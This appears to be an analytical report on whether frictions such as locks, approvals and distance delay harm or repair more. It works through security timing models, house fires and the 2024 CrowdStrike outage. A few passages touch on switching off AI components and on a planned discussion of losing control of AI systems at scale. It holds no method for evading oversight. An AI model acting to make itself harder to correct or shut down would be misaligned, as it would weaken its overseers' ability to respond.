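# When frictions slow recovery more than they slow damage

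## Friction, damage and repair: the question and its terms

Outside physics, friction means anything that makes an action slower or harder without preventing it. A locked front door delays a burglar, but it also delays a firefighter who has no key. Engineers, security specialists and people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often count friction as a protection because it slows the spread of harm and gives people time to react. But the people reacting face obstacles too, often the same ones. Whether friction leaves them with more time or less depends on whether it slows the harm or the response more, and this varies from one failure to the next.

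The word has had this wider sense for about two centuries. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, in *On War*, used it for difficulties that people without experience of war cannot picture: "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." Friction can be physical, such as distance or a lock, or institutional, such as a required signature or an office that closes at six. Writers on institutions differ in how favorably they view it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, calls excessive or unjustified friction "sludge", with paperwork as the standard example. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, thinks most friction is bad by default, but warns that some of it is "load bearing", meaning that other arrangements work only because a certain action remains annoying.

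### One door, two delays

A lock rarely makes burglary impossible, but it does slow the burglar down. The European standard for burglar-resistant doors has six classes, based on the kind of attacker the door should hold off. *Testing services for burglary resistance*, from BFH, a Swiss university that tests doors by attacking them, describes these attackers. They range from an opportunist with simple tools and little time, who avoids noise, to a well-prepared burglar who uses an angle grinder and worries little about being heard. A few minutes of resistance may be enough against the opportunist.

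A fire crew is more like the second burglar, since it brings power tools and has no reason to be quiet. But its deadline depends on the fire, which may leave it very little time. Miami-Dade Fire Rescue, in its *Safety Tips*, accepts that security bars may keep intruders out but warns that bars and locked doors also impede rescuers. In August 2011, a mother and her two daughters died in a house fire in Columbus, Georgia, where burglar bars with a dead bolt blocked the front door. The fire marshal, Ricky Shores, estimated that such bars can delay firefighters by 90 seconds, according to Fire Engineering News' *Fatal GA Fire Exposes Dangers of Home Security Measures* (2011). The neighbourhood had seen three homicides in a week and a half, so residents had reason to want bars. Shores said that a minute could matter, but he did not claim that the 90 seconds decided these three deaths.

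The bars on that door guard against one harm, but they delayed the response to the fire without slowing the fire itself. An ordinary bedroom door differs because it stands between the fire and the sleeper. In the house-fire experiments behind the Fire Safety Research Institute's *Close Before You Doze*, bedrooms with the door closed averaged below 100°F (38°C), while bedrooms with the door open averaged above 1,000°F (about 540°C). A closed door may delay a rescuer by a second or two, but the person behind it can survive much longer.

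Owners can also remove the delay for one side only. Quick-release bars open from the inside without a key. With the Cedar Rapids Fire Department's *Knox Box Rapid Entry System*, owners leave their keys in a secure box for firefighters, so the door stays locked to everyone else.

### The argument that friction buys time, and the challenge to it

According to the common argument, friction limits damage by slowing its spread. Distance, locked rooms, and the need for people to approve a payment or carry a part between buildings all add delays, which give somebody time to notice the problem, work out its cause and contain it. Without those delays, a single mistake can affect everything before anyone notices.

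Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) make this argument about whole societies in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. They write that for most of history, slow information and limited technical power kept the damage from incoherent decisions fairly local, slow and at least partly reversible, and they expect advanced AI to erode that margin. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they expect slow adoption to give institutions time to adjust to AI. Sornette and colleagues offer a historical sketch and don't measure how much time any particular delay gave anyone. The sketch is still plausible, and the bedroom door is a small example of the same effect.

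This argument leaves out the delays to containment and repair. The people who do that work also have to cross distances, wait for approvals and get parts. If a friction delays the damage by ten minutes and the repair by an hour, responders have fifty minutes less than they would have had without it, whereas if the two delays were reversed, they would have fifty minutes more.

A friction shortens the time available for an effective response when it delays the people who must detect and fix the failure by more than it delays the harm. This claim does not assume that friction usually hurts. It also does not imply that a lock should be removed because it slows repair, since removing it may let in whatever it was keeping out.

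A slow response can still be adequate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a case in which important new AI capabilities reach the public faster than anyone can assess them and put an adequate response in place. Even then, the safeguards may be adequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and developers can hold back a release until further controls are ready. Similarly, after a fire or power cut, taking a week to make a repair does no harm if the loss it prevents would have taken a month to arrive.

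### Four quantities on one timeline

To compare the delays, it helps to put them on a single line that begins when the failure begins.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Harm time (H) | From the start of a failure to the loss that the responders want to prevent |
| Detection time (D) | From the start of a failure until someone able to act knows of it |
| Response time (R) | From detection until the response takes effect, including deciding, getting access and acting |
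| Effective response window (W) | The part of the harm time that remains after detection and response: H minus D minus R |

The response arrives with time to spare if the window is above zero and too late if it is below zero. Engineers who run chemical plants and refineries already use a measure similar to harm time. *Process Safety Time*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, covers the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. An automatic safety system must complete its response within that period, even under the worst conditions.

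The Fire Safety Research Institute's *New Comparison of Natural and Synthetic Home Furnishings* reports how long four pairs of furnished living rooms took to reach flashover, the point at which nearly all the exposed surfaces in a room ignite almost at once. Rooms with synthetic furnishings reached it in between 3 minutes 20 seconds and 4 minutes 50 seconds. Of the rooms with mostly natural materials, one took 29 and a half minutes and the other three took more than 30.

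*Key Requirements for Emergency Services in NFPA 1710*, a 2020 New Berlin Fire Department fact sheet on the American standard for career fire departments, lists response targets of 64 seconds to process the alarm, 80 seconds for the crew to turn out and 240 seconds for the first engine to arrive. A department that just meets all three takes 6 minutes 24 seconds to reach the house, and the crew then needs more time to get inside.

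Suppose someone reaches the emergency operator one minute after the sofa catches fire. In the slowest of the synthetic rooms, the fire engine arrives about two and a half minutes after flashover, and barred doors delay entry by another 90 seconds. In the quickest of the natural rooms, the crew arrives 22 minutes before flashover and, even with the bars, gets inside with more than 20 minutes left. The bars change the outcome only if the loss would occur during the 90 seconds they add. For example, if smoke takes eight minutes to overcome a child asleep upstairs, the crew reaches the door 36 seconds before then, but the bars keep it from getting inside until 54 seconds after.

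The child's eight minutes are made up, but they show that harm time belongs to a particular loss, which is easy to miss in the definitions. In a single fire, the sofa, the room, the sleeper upstairs and the house next door each have their own harm time, so a response can come too late for the first two but with time to spare for the last. An estimate of how much time a friction gives is therefore of little use unless we know which loss it refers to.

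Detection and response are also hard to separate after the event. When a four-year-old girl died in a house fire in Harris County, Texas, in 2025, firefighters had to cut through burglar bars to get in, and the house had no smoke detectors (Click2Houston, *Burglar bars raise safety concerns after deadly Harris County house fire*, 2025). The bars lengthened the response and the missing detectors probably delayed detection, but the report doesn't give enough information to tell which mattered more. The combination seems to be common. The Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office notes that homes where bars trap several people in a fatal fire often have no working smoke alarm.

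Response time (R) includes preparation as well as travel and hands-on repair. In building evacuations, occupants often spend longer getting ready to leave than they spend on the stairs. Organisations similarly spend time finding out who is in charge, holding meetings and waiting for signatures before anyone touches the broken equipment, and all of this counts towards R.

### Stopping and restoring

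A response can aim to stop damage from spreading or to restore what the damage took away. Restoring can take far longer. A crew may put out a kitchen fire in half an hour, but the family may then wait months for a usable kitchen. Someone who says that a failure was "over in an hour" could mean either that the damage had stopped spreading or that what was lost had been restored.

For a kitchen, the wait is mostly an expense and a nuisance, but it becomes a serious harm when people depend on what failed. Suppose engineers stop a power cut from spreading within minutes, and a hospital in the affected area has two days of backup fuel. Its harm time started when the grid went down, and containing the cut does not help its patients, who need the power restored. Water pumps, phone masts and pharmacies may also be running down reserves, some of which last much less than two days. A slow restoration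 can therefore make a failure that did little direct damage very harmful. Responders have one window for stopping the failure and another for restoring service, and they can meet the first but miss the second.

Stopping a system sometimes causes the loss of service. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) come close to this point in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, in a scheme for judging whether human operators can step in before an AI component causes an accident. They list four factors: the delay between the AI's output and its effect, how well people can observe the system, how much attention they pay to it, and "correctability", meaning how well an operator can manage the incident once it is discovered. Correctability is high if the operator can switch the AI off without disrupting the rest of the system, or if a backup can take over quickly. It is low if the system cannot keep working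 without the AI and there is no alternative to it. In the second case, switching the AI off may leave everyone who relied on the service worse off until a replacement is built, even if the off switch works perfectly.

### Machine speed and local repair

AI makes this question acute because software acts and copies itself at machine speed, while much of what it can damage is in particular places, where people have to repair it. Williams and Yampolskiy give automated stock trading as an example of a system that can go from apparent normality to catastrophe before its operators realise that anything is wrong. Some repairs are just as fast. An engineer can withdraw a bad instruction from a million machines about as quickly as a colleague sent it out, provided that the machines can still receive the correction. If they can't, somebody has to go to them, as technicians had to in the CrowdStrike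 outage of July 2024, when a faulty security update crashed Windows computers around the world.

AI can also remove a friction from one side and leave it in place on the other. Lawsuits are expensive and tedious to file, and Zvi Mowshowitz argues that courts have come to rely on this. If AI does the filing, many more suits become worth bringing, but judges have no more time to hear them. AI will also help defendants, though Mowshowitz expects this to be only a partial remedy.

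Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that slow adoption inside organisations holds back AI's effects on jobs but not its use by attackers, who can skip that process entirely. A hospital that wants to defend itself with the same tools probably has to go through it. The paper also describes a case in which friction favours defenders. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, whatever an AI system has explained, and defenders can raise each of these obstacles without slowing themselves down much.

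Evidence from AI itself is thin. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is little concrete research on how well measures to build society's resilience work against harms from AI. Much of the evidence in this report therefore comes from older failures in computer networks, power grids and locked buildings. The report starts with the arithmetic of the response window, then covers failures in which repair lagged behind damage, systems in which friction protects, the record of AI systems so far, and the prospect of losing control of them on a large scale.

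## The arithmetic of when friction shortens the response window

People who guard shops, computer networks and nuclear plants have long compared the time an intruder needs with the time the defenders need. Most of the arithmetic for the response window comes from two of their methods. Winn Schwartau's time-based security measures both times from the start of the attack, while a method from Sandia Laboratories measures them from the alarm. The two methods give the same answer for a single attack, but the Sandia method makes it much easier to see which frictions are useful.

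### Protection, detection and reaction

Schwartau, a writer on computer security, measures a barrier by how long it withstands an attack. The time a safe resists a particular cutting torch, for example, is its protection time, P. He compares this with the time needed to detect the attack, D, and the time needed to react, R. The owner is secure if P > D + R.

His example is a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window that breaks at the first blow, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break-in within a second. Someone then has to check the call and send a car, which the robbers assume takes two minutes. The shop is therefore exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner has to ask how much a robber can carry off in that time. If the window held for three minutes, the police would arrive 59 seconds before it broke.

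Schwartau does the same calculation for an office network. The software detects an intruder in 10 seconds, but it takes two minutes to notify somebody, five minutes for that person to get to where they can act, and two minutes to fix the problem. The total is 9 minutes 10 seconds, more than three quarters of which is spent notifying the person and waiting for them to get into position. He admits that five minutes is generous, given lunch hours, weekends and people asleep at home. He sets P at zero here too, because nobody knows how long a firewall will hold.

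*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models this idea as a mathematical game and looks for real values in a public database of data breaches. Of 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malicious software, only 150 had an exact discovery time, and the average was 198 days. Five had an exact time for the theft of the data, and four of those also had an exact discovery time. In all four, the thief took the data before anyone discovered the breach. In one case, the theft took two days and discovery took fifteen. Even a response without friction would have come too late to prevent these thefts. Four cases are very few, and a database of disclosed breaches probably leaves out most of the attacks that somebody stopped in time. The bottleneck can also be reaction rather than discovery, as with the hijacked airliner in the paper's introduction, which landed before the Swiss Air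 Force started work for the day.

### Only the delay after the alarm counts

The Sandia method is called EASI, for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented it as a way to estimate, with only a pocket calculator, the chance that guards will arrive in time to interrupt an intruder. The user lists the intruder's tasks in order, estimates how long each takes, and marks where the sensors are. Guards alerted by a given sensor are in time if they can arrive before the intruder finishes the remaining tasks.

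*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) works through an example in which a saboteur wants to reach a vital component inside a nuclear facility and the guards need four minutes to get there.

| Saboteur's task | Minutes | Sensor at the start of the task | Minutes left at that sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the boundary fence | 2.0 | None | |
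| Cross the first half of the open ground | 1.0 | None | |
| Cross the second half | 1.0 | Camera | 7.6 |
| Break through the outer door | 3.0 | None | |
| Walk to the inner door | 0.5 | Outer-door sensor | 3.6 |
| Break through the inner door | 3.0 | None | |
| Reach the component | 0.1 | Inner-door sensor | 0.1 |

The guards have only a 35% chance of interrupting the saboteur, even though he needs 10.6 minutes in all and they take four minutes on average to respond. The camera would give them plenty of time, but it has a 30% chance of spotting him and the alarm has a 90% chance of getting through, so it alerts them only 27% of the time. The outer-door sensor is much more reliable, but it reacts only once he is through the door, with 3.6 minutes left. The guards then arrive 24 seconds too late on average, and interrupt him only if they are unusually quick or he is unusually slow. This sensor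 adds about 8 percentage points to the chance of interruption. The inner-door sensor leaves them six seconds, which is too short to help.

The critical detection point is the last moment at which an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond, and we find it by counting back from the end of the intruder's task. For this saboteur it comes four minutes before the end, while he is still working on the outer door. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology* gives an example of the same calculation for a thief and a response time of 100 seconds. The thief spends 60 seconds freeing the material from its tie-downs, 10 leaving the building, 30 crossing the ground to the fence and 10 getting back over it, for a total of 110. An alarm as he starts on the tie-downs leaves the guards 10 seconds to spare, while an alarm as he finishes them,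 with 50 seconds of his task left, comes 50 seconds too late.

Suppose the owner of Bennett and Sasser's facility builds a stronger fence, which takes four minutes to get through instead of two. The saboteur now needs 12.6 minutes, but every alarm also comes two minutes later, so the chance of interrupting him is still 35%. In Schwartau's terms, P and D have both risen by two minutes. His inequality gives the right answer if we change both, but it is easy to add the two minutes to P and forget that the fence also delays detection. The money would be better spent on a sensor that reacts when the saboteur first touches the outer door. This would leave the guards 6.6 minutes and, by Bennett and Sasser's formula, raise the chance of interruption to 91%. They get the same figure by cutting the guards' response time from four minutes to two.

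Security trainers teach this as a rule. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Facility Characterization* states that "delay before detection is deterrence", and the US National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) still lists "delay after detection" as a principle. Deterrence may be worth having. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military handbook, accepts that bars on the windows may put off a casual thief. But Mary Lynn Garcia, a former Sandia specialist, told Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, that a thief who goes down the street to attack something else has still not been stopped. Deterrence has no effect on accidents such as a fire or a faulty software update, although a fire may burn out before it gets through the barrier.

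### The condition

Suppose that a friction adds h to the harm time (H), d to the detection time (D) and r to the response time (R). The effective response window (W) becomes

(H + h) − (D + d) − (R + r) = W + h − d − r.

The friction shortens the window exactly when d + r > h. Even then, the responders may have enough time, as with the burglar bars.

In Bennett and Sasser's saboteur example, the chance of interruption depends heavily on where a friction falls. Each row of the next table changes one thing in the example and gives the new chance of interruption, calculated with their formula. All times are in minutes.

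| Change | h | d | r | Change in window | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| Fence takes one minute longer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| Inner door takes one minute longer, guards have a key | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 87% |
| Same door, and it delays the guards by one minute | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 35% |
| Same door, and it delays the guards by two minutes | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 27% |
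| Guards must phone a supervisor for one minute | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 27% |

The same inner door can more than double the chance of stopping the saboteur or reduce it, depending only on what the guards have to do to get through. In the last two rows, the door sensor contributes almost nothing, and the remaining 27% comes from the camera. Bennett and Sasser also assume that the guards can at least delay the saboteur once they arrive. Any time they need to do that is also part of R.

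The added detection time, d, can be negative. A burglar makes more noise smashing a door than opening one quietly, and if two people must approve a payment, a second person looks at it. Such frictions may bring detection forward by more than they delay the response. Other frictions can delay detection. A leak in a locked room that nobody enters for weeks may go unnoticed until the ceiling below collapses.

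Delaying thieves at the right point can give slow guards enough time to respond. In another Oak Ridge example, thieves who have just broken into a building need another 100 seconds to finish, and the guards need 140 seconds to reach them. Oak Ridge adds cameras, a second door and restraints on the two containers the thieves want. The restraints take 60 seconds to cut, so the thieves now need 160 seconds from the same point. The trainers' rating of the guards' chance of reaching them in time rises from "very low" to "very high". The second door adds 25 seconds to the theft, but these come before Oak Ridge starts counting, so they are not part of the 160.

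### When every delay grows by the same factor

Some frictions lengthen all three times by the same factor, as deep snow might for a burglar, the neighbour who goes for help and the police car. If everything takes c times as long, the window becomes cH − cD − cR, which is c times W. A uniform slowdown therefore enlarges a surplus or shortfall of time but can't turn one into the other. Suppose the burglar needs ten minutes, the neighbour raises the alarm after four, and the police take another eight. The police arrive two minutes late, or four minutes late if snow doubles all three times. If they needed only five minutes in clear weather, they would arrive with one minute to spare, or two in the snow.

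So friction that slows everything does not necessarily make the world safer, even though everyone has more time. It changes the outcome only if it affects damage and recovery differently. It often does, because friction doesn't slow some processes. A hospital generator burns fuel at the same rate in the snow, so a storm that doubles the repair crew's travel time leaves the hospital's harm time unchanged.

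Speeding up both an attack and the response to it can also make the response too late, if one step stays slow. Suppose an attack on a company takes 100 minutes, detection takes 20, and the response takes 60, of which 30 is a wait for a manager's signature. The company has 20 minutes to spare. If better software makes everything ten times faster except the signature, the attack takes 10 minutes, detection 2 and the response 33. The company is now 25 minutes late, even though nobody has added any friction, because the attack is no longer slow enough to allow for the 30-minute wait.

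In the extreme case, a failure happens too fast for any responder to act in time. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where a fast failure can leave too little time for active protection. The collider therefore also relies on passive protection, such as absorbers that catch stray particles whether or not anyone has detected the fault.

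### Steps in sequence and units per crew

So far each friction has had a single h and a single r, but when damage spreads across many machines, both depend on how many times the friction applies. The model below is this report's own and leaves out a good deal.

Suppose a friction adds a delay δ to every step, whether the step spreads the damage or repairs it. If the damage needs s sequential steps to reach everything, the friction adds sδ to the harm time. If k crews share the repair of N machines equally, each crew repairs N/k machines, and the friction adds Nδ/k to the response time. Leaving detection aside, the friction shortens the window when N/k > s, meaning each crew has more machines to repair than the damage has steps to take.

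Damage that copies itself spreads in very few steps. If each infected machine infects ten others, a single infection leads to a million in the sixth generation. Crews repairing by hand must fix the machines one at a time. If friction adds five minutes to each generation of infection and to each repair, the spread takes 30 minutes longer. With 1,000 crews, each has 1,000 machines to fix, so the repair takes 5,000 minutes longer, or about 83 hours. Reducing that delay to 30 minutes would take nearly 167,000 crews.

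| Machines | Steps of spread | Added to the spread | Machines per crew | Added to the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 15 minutes | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 4,000 | 4 | 20 minutes | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 10,000 | 4 | 20 minutes | 10 | 50 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 30 minutes | 1,000 | 83 hours |

With 1,000 crews, the friction delays damage and recovery equally at 4,000 machines. With fewer machines, it delays damage more than recovery, so responders gain time. With many more machines, it delays recovery far more than damage, because a tenfold increase in machines adds only one step to the damage but gives each crew ten times as much work.

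The result depends on damage that branches. If a thief has to open 40 locked storerooms one by one, and each lock takes five minutes, the locks delay him by 200 minutes. Four guards who have to open the same locks to check the rooms can divide them up and lose only 50 minutes each. Here the friction helps the defenders because only they can work in parallel.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that the number of crews is fixed. Five extra minutes on each of a million machines adds about 83,000 crew-hours. If the number of crews doubled at the end of each day, this extra work would take about 51 hours instead of 83. If all the owners could repair their own machines at the same time, the friction would add five minutes in total. Crews can also repair the most urgent machines first. If only 10,000 are urgent, the friction delays those repairs by 50 minutes, which is still more than it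 delays the spread. If an engineer can send one correction to every machine over the network, nobody needs to visit them.

The model also assumes that all the damage happens before any repair begins. When the two overlap, the damage may never reach its full extent. *Defense in Depth* (2019) models attackers who break through a network's defences while defenders look for the broken ones and repair them. The number of broken defences rises at first, then levels off once the defenders repair them as fast as the attackers break them.

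A more serious objection is that the extra 30 minutes may be worth much more than their length suggests. Suppose that each generation of the infection takes five minutes without the friction and ten with it, and that an engineer can halt the spread everywhere at once, 20 minutes after it begins. Without the friction, the infection completes four generations, and about 11,000 machines need repair. With it, the infection completes only two, and about 110 do. No crew then has more than one machine to visit, so the friction adds five minutes to the repair but spares almost 11,000 machines. This is the best case for friction, and it assumes that the friction doesn't delay the engineer's command. If the command is also delayed by 20 minutes, the infection still completes four generations, and the crews have to repair 11,000 machines while the friction slows them down.

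### When the times are uncertain

Nobody knows the three times exactly, so a window of ten minutes usually means ten minutes on average. If the window follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five minutes, the response is late about one time in 44. With a standard deviation of ten minutes, it is late about one time in six, even though the average window is still ten minutes.

Friction can make failure more likely by making response times more variable, even when the response is fast enough on average. If the key to a plant room is usually on its hook but sometimes in the pocket of someone who has gone home, the lock adds little to the average response time but makes the slowest responses much slower. The lock may then make failure more likely even if it delays the harm by as much as it delays the average response. When the response is too slow on average, more variation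 helps. In Bennett and Sasser, guards responding to an outer-door alarm are 24 seconds too slow on average, and they catch the saboteur about one time in eight only because the times vary.

Average times can mislead about whether a response will come before the harm. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, gives an example in which harm takes 50 seconds on average and detection takes 10. Both times follow exponential distributions, so many cases are much quicker than average and a few are much slower. If the response takes effect immediately, it prevents the harm 83% of the time. If it takes 30 seconds, this falls to 46%, and even instant detection would raise it only to 55%. The rates are invented for illustration, but any fixed delay in the response limits what faster detection can achieve.

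Suppose now that the 30 seconds come from a friction that also makes every harm take twice as long. The chance of preventing the harm falls from 83% to 67%, even though the average window grows from 40 seconds to 60. The average window grows because the friction adds an average of 50 seconds to the harm and only 30 to the response. But a failure that would have taken ten seconds is delayed by only ten, while the response to it is still delayed by 30. About 45% of failures would have taken less than 30 seconds, and the friction shortens the window for all of them. If it had instead added a flat 50 seconds to every harm, the chance of prevention would have risen to 98%. We therefore have to compare d + r with h for each kind of failure, especially the fast ones, which leave the least time to spare.

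### Loss that builds up while machines wait

The response window assumes an all-or-nothing outcome, which fits the case of a saboteur at a vital component. But in Schwartau's jewellery shop, the loss grows with every second the robbers are inside, and losses from most breakdowns also grow with time. A machine out of service for two days costs its owner more than one out for an hour.

In 2003 the earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and his colleagues proposed measuring this kind of loss by plotting how well a system works over time, as a percentage of normal. An earthquake makes the line drop at once, and repair brings it back up. The total loss is the area between this line and full service, which engineers call the resilience triangle because of its rough shape. If N units fail together and crews repair them at an even rate over T hours, the average unit waits T/2 hours, so the loss is NT/2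 unit-hours.

For the million machines, the friction lengthens the repair by 83 hours, which adds about 42 million machine-hours of lost service. It also delays the damage to each machine by up to 30 minutes, which saves at most half a million machine-hours. If nobody uses those 30 minutes to stop the spread, the friction causes about 80 times as much lost service as it prevents.

If crews start with the quickest jobs, the loss is less than NT/2 because units return faster at first. If no unit can return until the last repair is finished, as when every house on a street depends on one cable, the loss doubles from NT/2 to NT.

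Two outages with the same area can also affect people differently. A thousand buildings without power, repaired evenly over ten hours, lose 5,000 building-hours, and so do a hundred buildings repaired evenly over a hundred hours. If one of the buildings is a hospital with two days of fuel, it is safe in the first outage, whatever the order of repair. In the second, about half the buildings are still without power when the fuel runs out, so the patients' safety depends on the hospital's place in the repair queue.

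## Damage that reaches every machine at once and repair that goes machine by machine

The outage of 19 July 2024 came close to the worst case for that model, in which damage spreads in very few steps and someone has to go to each machine to repair it. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Airlines, banks and hospitals run it, and their copies download new instructions several times a day. One set of instructions that morning crashed the Windows computers that received it. The damage spread in a single step, from CrowdStrike to every customer's machine that was online, and people then had to repair many of those machines one at a time.

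### The faulty file

CrowdStrike sends out two kinds of update. New versions of the program go first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers can choose to stay a version or two behind. Detection rules, which tell the program what to look for, went out without these stages because attackers change their methods quickly. The faulty file held detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), it was meant to catch attackers who misuse named pipes, which programs on Windows use to exchange data.

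CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. A rule of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because all the earlier rules, including those used in testing, accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never read it. When one of the new rules required a particular value there, Falcon read past the end of its list into invalid memory and crashed.

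An ordinary program that makes this mistake closes without crashing Windows. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that code there can't fail and restart on its own. When Falcon crashed, Windows therefore crashed too.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a corrected version at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as was any Windows computer that stayed off or offline for those 78 minutes. The release came early on Friday afternoon in Sydney but just after midnight in New York, so many American office desktops were probably off and escaped the crash,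 though nobody seems to have counted them.

Distance and locked doors didn't slow the file in reaching machines that were switched on. So h in the earlier condition was zero, and any delay these frictions caused the repairers shortened the response window by the same amount.

### Why the corrected file could not get in

Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so that malicious software can't start first. On a crashed machine, this meant that Windows started, Falcon loaded and read the faulty file from the disk, and Windows crashed and restarted. The corrected file was available over the internet from 05:27, but most of these machines crashed before they could download it.

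Some machines did manage to fetch the new file, because each restart gave them a short time, only seconds, to connect and download it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) therefore advises customers to try a restart first, preferably with a network cable plugged in, because a cable connects considerably faster than Wi-Fi. Some customers recovered their machines by restarting them several times, according to Microsoft's *KB5042421*. On 23 July, CrowdStrike also added the faulty file to Falcon's list of known threats, which gave well-connected machines another way to recover without help.

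For the rest, somebody had to carry out Microsoft's instructions at the keyboard:

1. Hold the power button for ten seconds to turn the computer off, then turn it on again.
2. Work through the recovery menus and choose safe mode, which starts Windows with only the software it needs.
3. Restart, and type in the recovery key if the disk is encrypted.
4. Open a command window and go to the CrowdStrike folder among the Windows drivers.
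5. Find the files whose names begin with C-00000291 and delete them.
6. Restart normally.

Deleting the file takes about a second. Nearly all the work is reaching the machine and getting it to start in a state where someone can delete the file.

Microsoft soon released a tool that ran from a USB stick and automated the deletion. Somebody still had to plug the stick into each computer, choose it from the start-up menu and sometimes enter the encryption key (Microsoft, 2024). Another version sent the repair over an office network, but it worked only for machines wired to the right part of the network, and a technician might first have to change the start-up settings on each one.

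Engineers could reach virtual machines in a cloud data centre more easily, without walking to each one, but they still had to repair them one at a time. They could detach the disk of a crashed machine, attach it to a healthy one, delete the file and put the disk back, or they could restore the whole machine from a copy saved before 04:09.

### How much work was it?

Dellsperger (2024), in *The CrowdStrike IT Outage*, puts the manual repair at about 30 minutes per computer. At that rate, repairing 8.5 million computers would take 4.25 million hours, or a year's work for more than 2,000 people.

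The true figure was probably much lower. Dellsperger, who writes for a consultancy, gives no source for the 30 minutes, and experts who spoke to ABC News (2024) thought each fix took no more than ten. TechSpot (2024) reported that staff at the accounting firm Grant Thornton Australia needed 20 minutes to repair each server by hand, but only three to five for each PC once an engineer had worked out how to enter the encryption keys with a barcode scanner. An unknown share of the 8.5 million machines also recovered through restarts, without a technician. The table shows how far these two corrections could lower the total.

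| Share of machines repaired by hand | 30 minutes each | 10 minutes each | 4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.25 million hours | 1.42 million hours | 570,000 hours |
| Half | 2.13 million hours | 710,000 hours | 280,000 hours |
| A quarter | 1.06 million hours | 350,000 hours | 140,000 hours |

Even the smallest figure is about 70 years of work for one person, and it includes only the four minutes at the keyboard, not travel to a branch office or time spent looking for a key.

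The total is a poor guide to how long any one customer waited, because customers didn't share technicians. A hospital that had fixed all its computers by lunchtime couldn't lend its staff to an airline. Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to its chief executive, Ed Bastian (OPB, *Delta's CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million*, 2024). At 20 minutes each, that is about 13,300 hours of work, which would take five and a half days with 100 technicians on duty at all times, or less than a day and a half with 400. Delta's staff then had to get the applications working together again, Fortune (2024) reported, so the resets were only part of the delay.

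Smaller organisations had the same problem. *The biggest-ever global outage* (Gergely, 2024) describes a picture one administrator posted of 120 laptops, part of a batch of 2,000 to be fixed over a weekend if possible. At ten minutes per laptop, fixing the whole batch would take seven people 48 hours without sleep.

### How quickly the machines came back

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file 78 minutes after releasing it. It reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors (installed copies of Falcon) were online by the afternoon of 24 July, California time, nearly six days after the release. The figure reached about 99% on 29 July, after nearly eleven days, which is about 200 times as long as CrowdStrike took to withdraw the file.

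CrowdStrike's percentages compare the number of Windows sensors online with the number a week earlier, and they include sensors on machines that never crashed. If CrowdStrike had 20 million of these sensors, the 3% missing on 24 July would be 600,000 machines, or about 7% of the 8.5 million that had crashed. The number online also varies by about 1% from week to week for ordinary reasons, such as people turning their computers off, as a spokesperson explained in Communications of the ACM's *How CrowdStrike Stopped Everything*. So the 99% figure is what we would expect if every machine had recovered, but with 20 million sensors, up to 200,000 machines could still have been broken.

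Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) independently measured the outage's effects on American hospitals in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. They were already scanning hospitals' internet services every few hours to look for ransomware attacks, so they had a record of what was normal. After the update, they found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data. Of the hospital services whose recovery they timed, 58.1% were back within six hours, while 7.8% were down for more than 48 hours.

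Six hours is fast for manual repair, which suggests that hospitals repaired the most important machines first. But the scans detected only internet-facing services, such as patient portals and systems for viewing medical images. A portal returns as soon as its server does, even if hundreds of desktop computers in the wards are still crashing, so individual machines probably recovered more slowly.

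Tully and colleagues judged that 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services they examined had a direct role in patient care, among them systems for monitoring unborn babies. A ward that loses its fetal monitors can't wait six hours for a repair and has to find another way to watch the babies within minutes.

### Who waits when crews are scarce

Power companies must decide what to repair first after every big storm, and they keep detailed records. In *Heterogeneous recovery guided by policies from large scale power failures*, Afsharinejad, Ji and Wilcox (2020) studied 53,070 faults from 172 events in part of New York State between 2011 and 2019. The events ranged from moderate disruptions to hurricanes. The company's policy, a common one, was to start with the faults that had cut off the most customers.

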